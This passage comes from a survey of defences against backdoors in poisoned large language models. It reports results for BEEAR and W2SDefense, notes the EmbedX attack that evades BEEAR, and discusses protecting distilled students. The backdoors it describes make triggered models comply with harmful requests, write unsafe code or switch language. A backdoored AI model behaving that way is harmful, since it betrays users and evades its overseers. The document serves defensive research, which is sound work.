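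The tests covered seven poisoned Llama 2 models and one Mistral model. The attacker had fine-tuned five of the Llama models directly, and the repair reduced their ASRs from between 82.5% and 90.8% to between 0% and 9.2%. The other two had been poisoned through human feedback, and their ASRs fell from at least 95% to 2.5% or less. When triggered, the Mistral model wrote unsafe code in 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and in none afterwards. Helpfulness scores didn't fall, although some of the poisoned models had low scores to begin with.

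Zeng and colleagues also searched for a sequence of tokens directly. When they knew the trigger's length and position, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 6.6%, but the search took 22.7 hours on eight high-end processors, compared with about six minutes for BEEAR. When they searched at the end of the prompt and the trigger was at the start, the ASR stayed at 79.2%, compared with 8.3% for BEEAR.

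BEEAR's main weakness is that the defender must anticipate the kind of behaviour the attacker planted. A search for "Sure" might miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web address. For the Mistral model, the defenders used unsafe code from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have.

Later tests of BEEAR had mixed results. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) reports ASRs between 4.9% and 19.7% after BEEAR when the attacker had put wrong answers in the training data, but between 61.7% and 92.8% when the answers were correct. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models but not on Llama models. It also cites the EmbedX attack, which limits how far the trigger shifts the inner vectors and leaves BEEAR with almost no effect.

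### Learning from a small clean teacher

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, reverse the usual roles. In their method, W2SDefense, the student is a large poisoned model and the teacher is a small clean one, such as BERT. They first train the teacher on clean, labelled examples of the task. The student then learns from those examples through LoRA, minimising

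$$\alpha L_{\text{labels}}+\beta L_{\text{outputs}}+\gamma L_{\text{features}}.$$

The three terms reward correct answers, agreement with the teacher's probabilities, and similarity between the two models' final inner vectors. An extra layer in the teacher makes these vectors the same length.

In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, W2SDefense cut the attack success rate of a rare-word trigger in Llama 3 from 99.8% to 2.2%, while accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.8%. It did worse in sorting news articles into four topics, where a trigger based on sentence structure still worked 37.6% of the time in Llama 3 and 46.8% in Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to clean models and found almost no change in accuracy, a check that ABD lacks.

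Most of the benefit comes from training the student to match the teacher's inner vectors. In a test on Llama 3 with a whole sentence as the trigger, training on labels alone left the attack success rate at 99.9%. Adding the teacher's probabilities lowered it to 84.3%, whereas adding its inner vectors lowered it to 5.4%.

### Protecting a student during distillation

BEEAR and W2SDefense both repair a model that is already poisoned, and neither paper tests whether its method can keep a backdoor out of a student during distillation. Zhao and colleagues mention ABD as related work but don't compare their method with it. No published work appears to test either method on a language-model student that inherited its backdoor.

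A user could apply BEEAR to the teacher before distillation or to the student afterwards. Repairing the student seems safer, because a repaired teacher might still pass on a weak backdoor, as with DHBE. BEEAR should suit a student that has learned to comply with harmful requests, but it would probably miss the switch to French unless the defender thought to list that as unwanted. W2SDefense needs a trustworthy small model that already does the task well, which is realistic for sorting reviews but less so for a general assistant.

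An adapted version of Self-Retrospection could add a pattern to the student's inner vectors and look for any large change in its output. This wouldn't require a list of unwanted behaviours, so it would cover unexpected ones, such as replying in French. But many patterns would turn the output into nonsense, and training the student to resist those might not weaken the backdoor.

Training the student on the teacher's text instead of its probabilities is simpler, and some evidence already supports it. In Mansurov and colleagues' tests, it kept triggered refusals near their original level, and students learning from general instructions gained as much on GPQA from text as from probabilities. This protection fails when enough prompts contain the trigger, and it may weaken when the student trains on millions of responses. Removing the triggered prompts would help, but the user doesn't know the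 trigger, and one made of words like "given" and "sentence" contains nothing unusual to search for.
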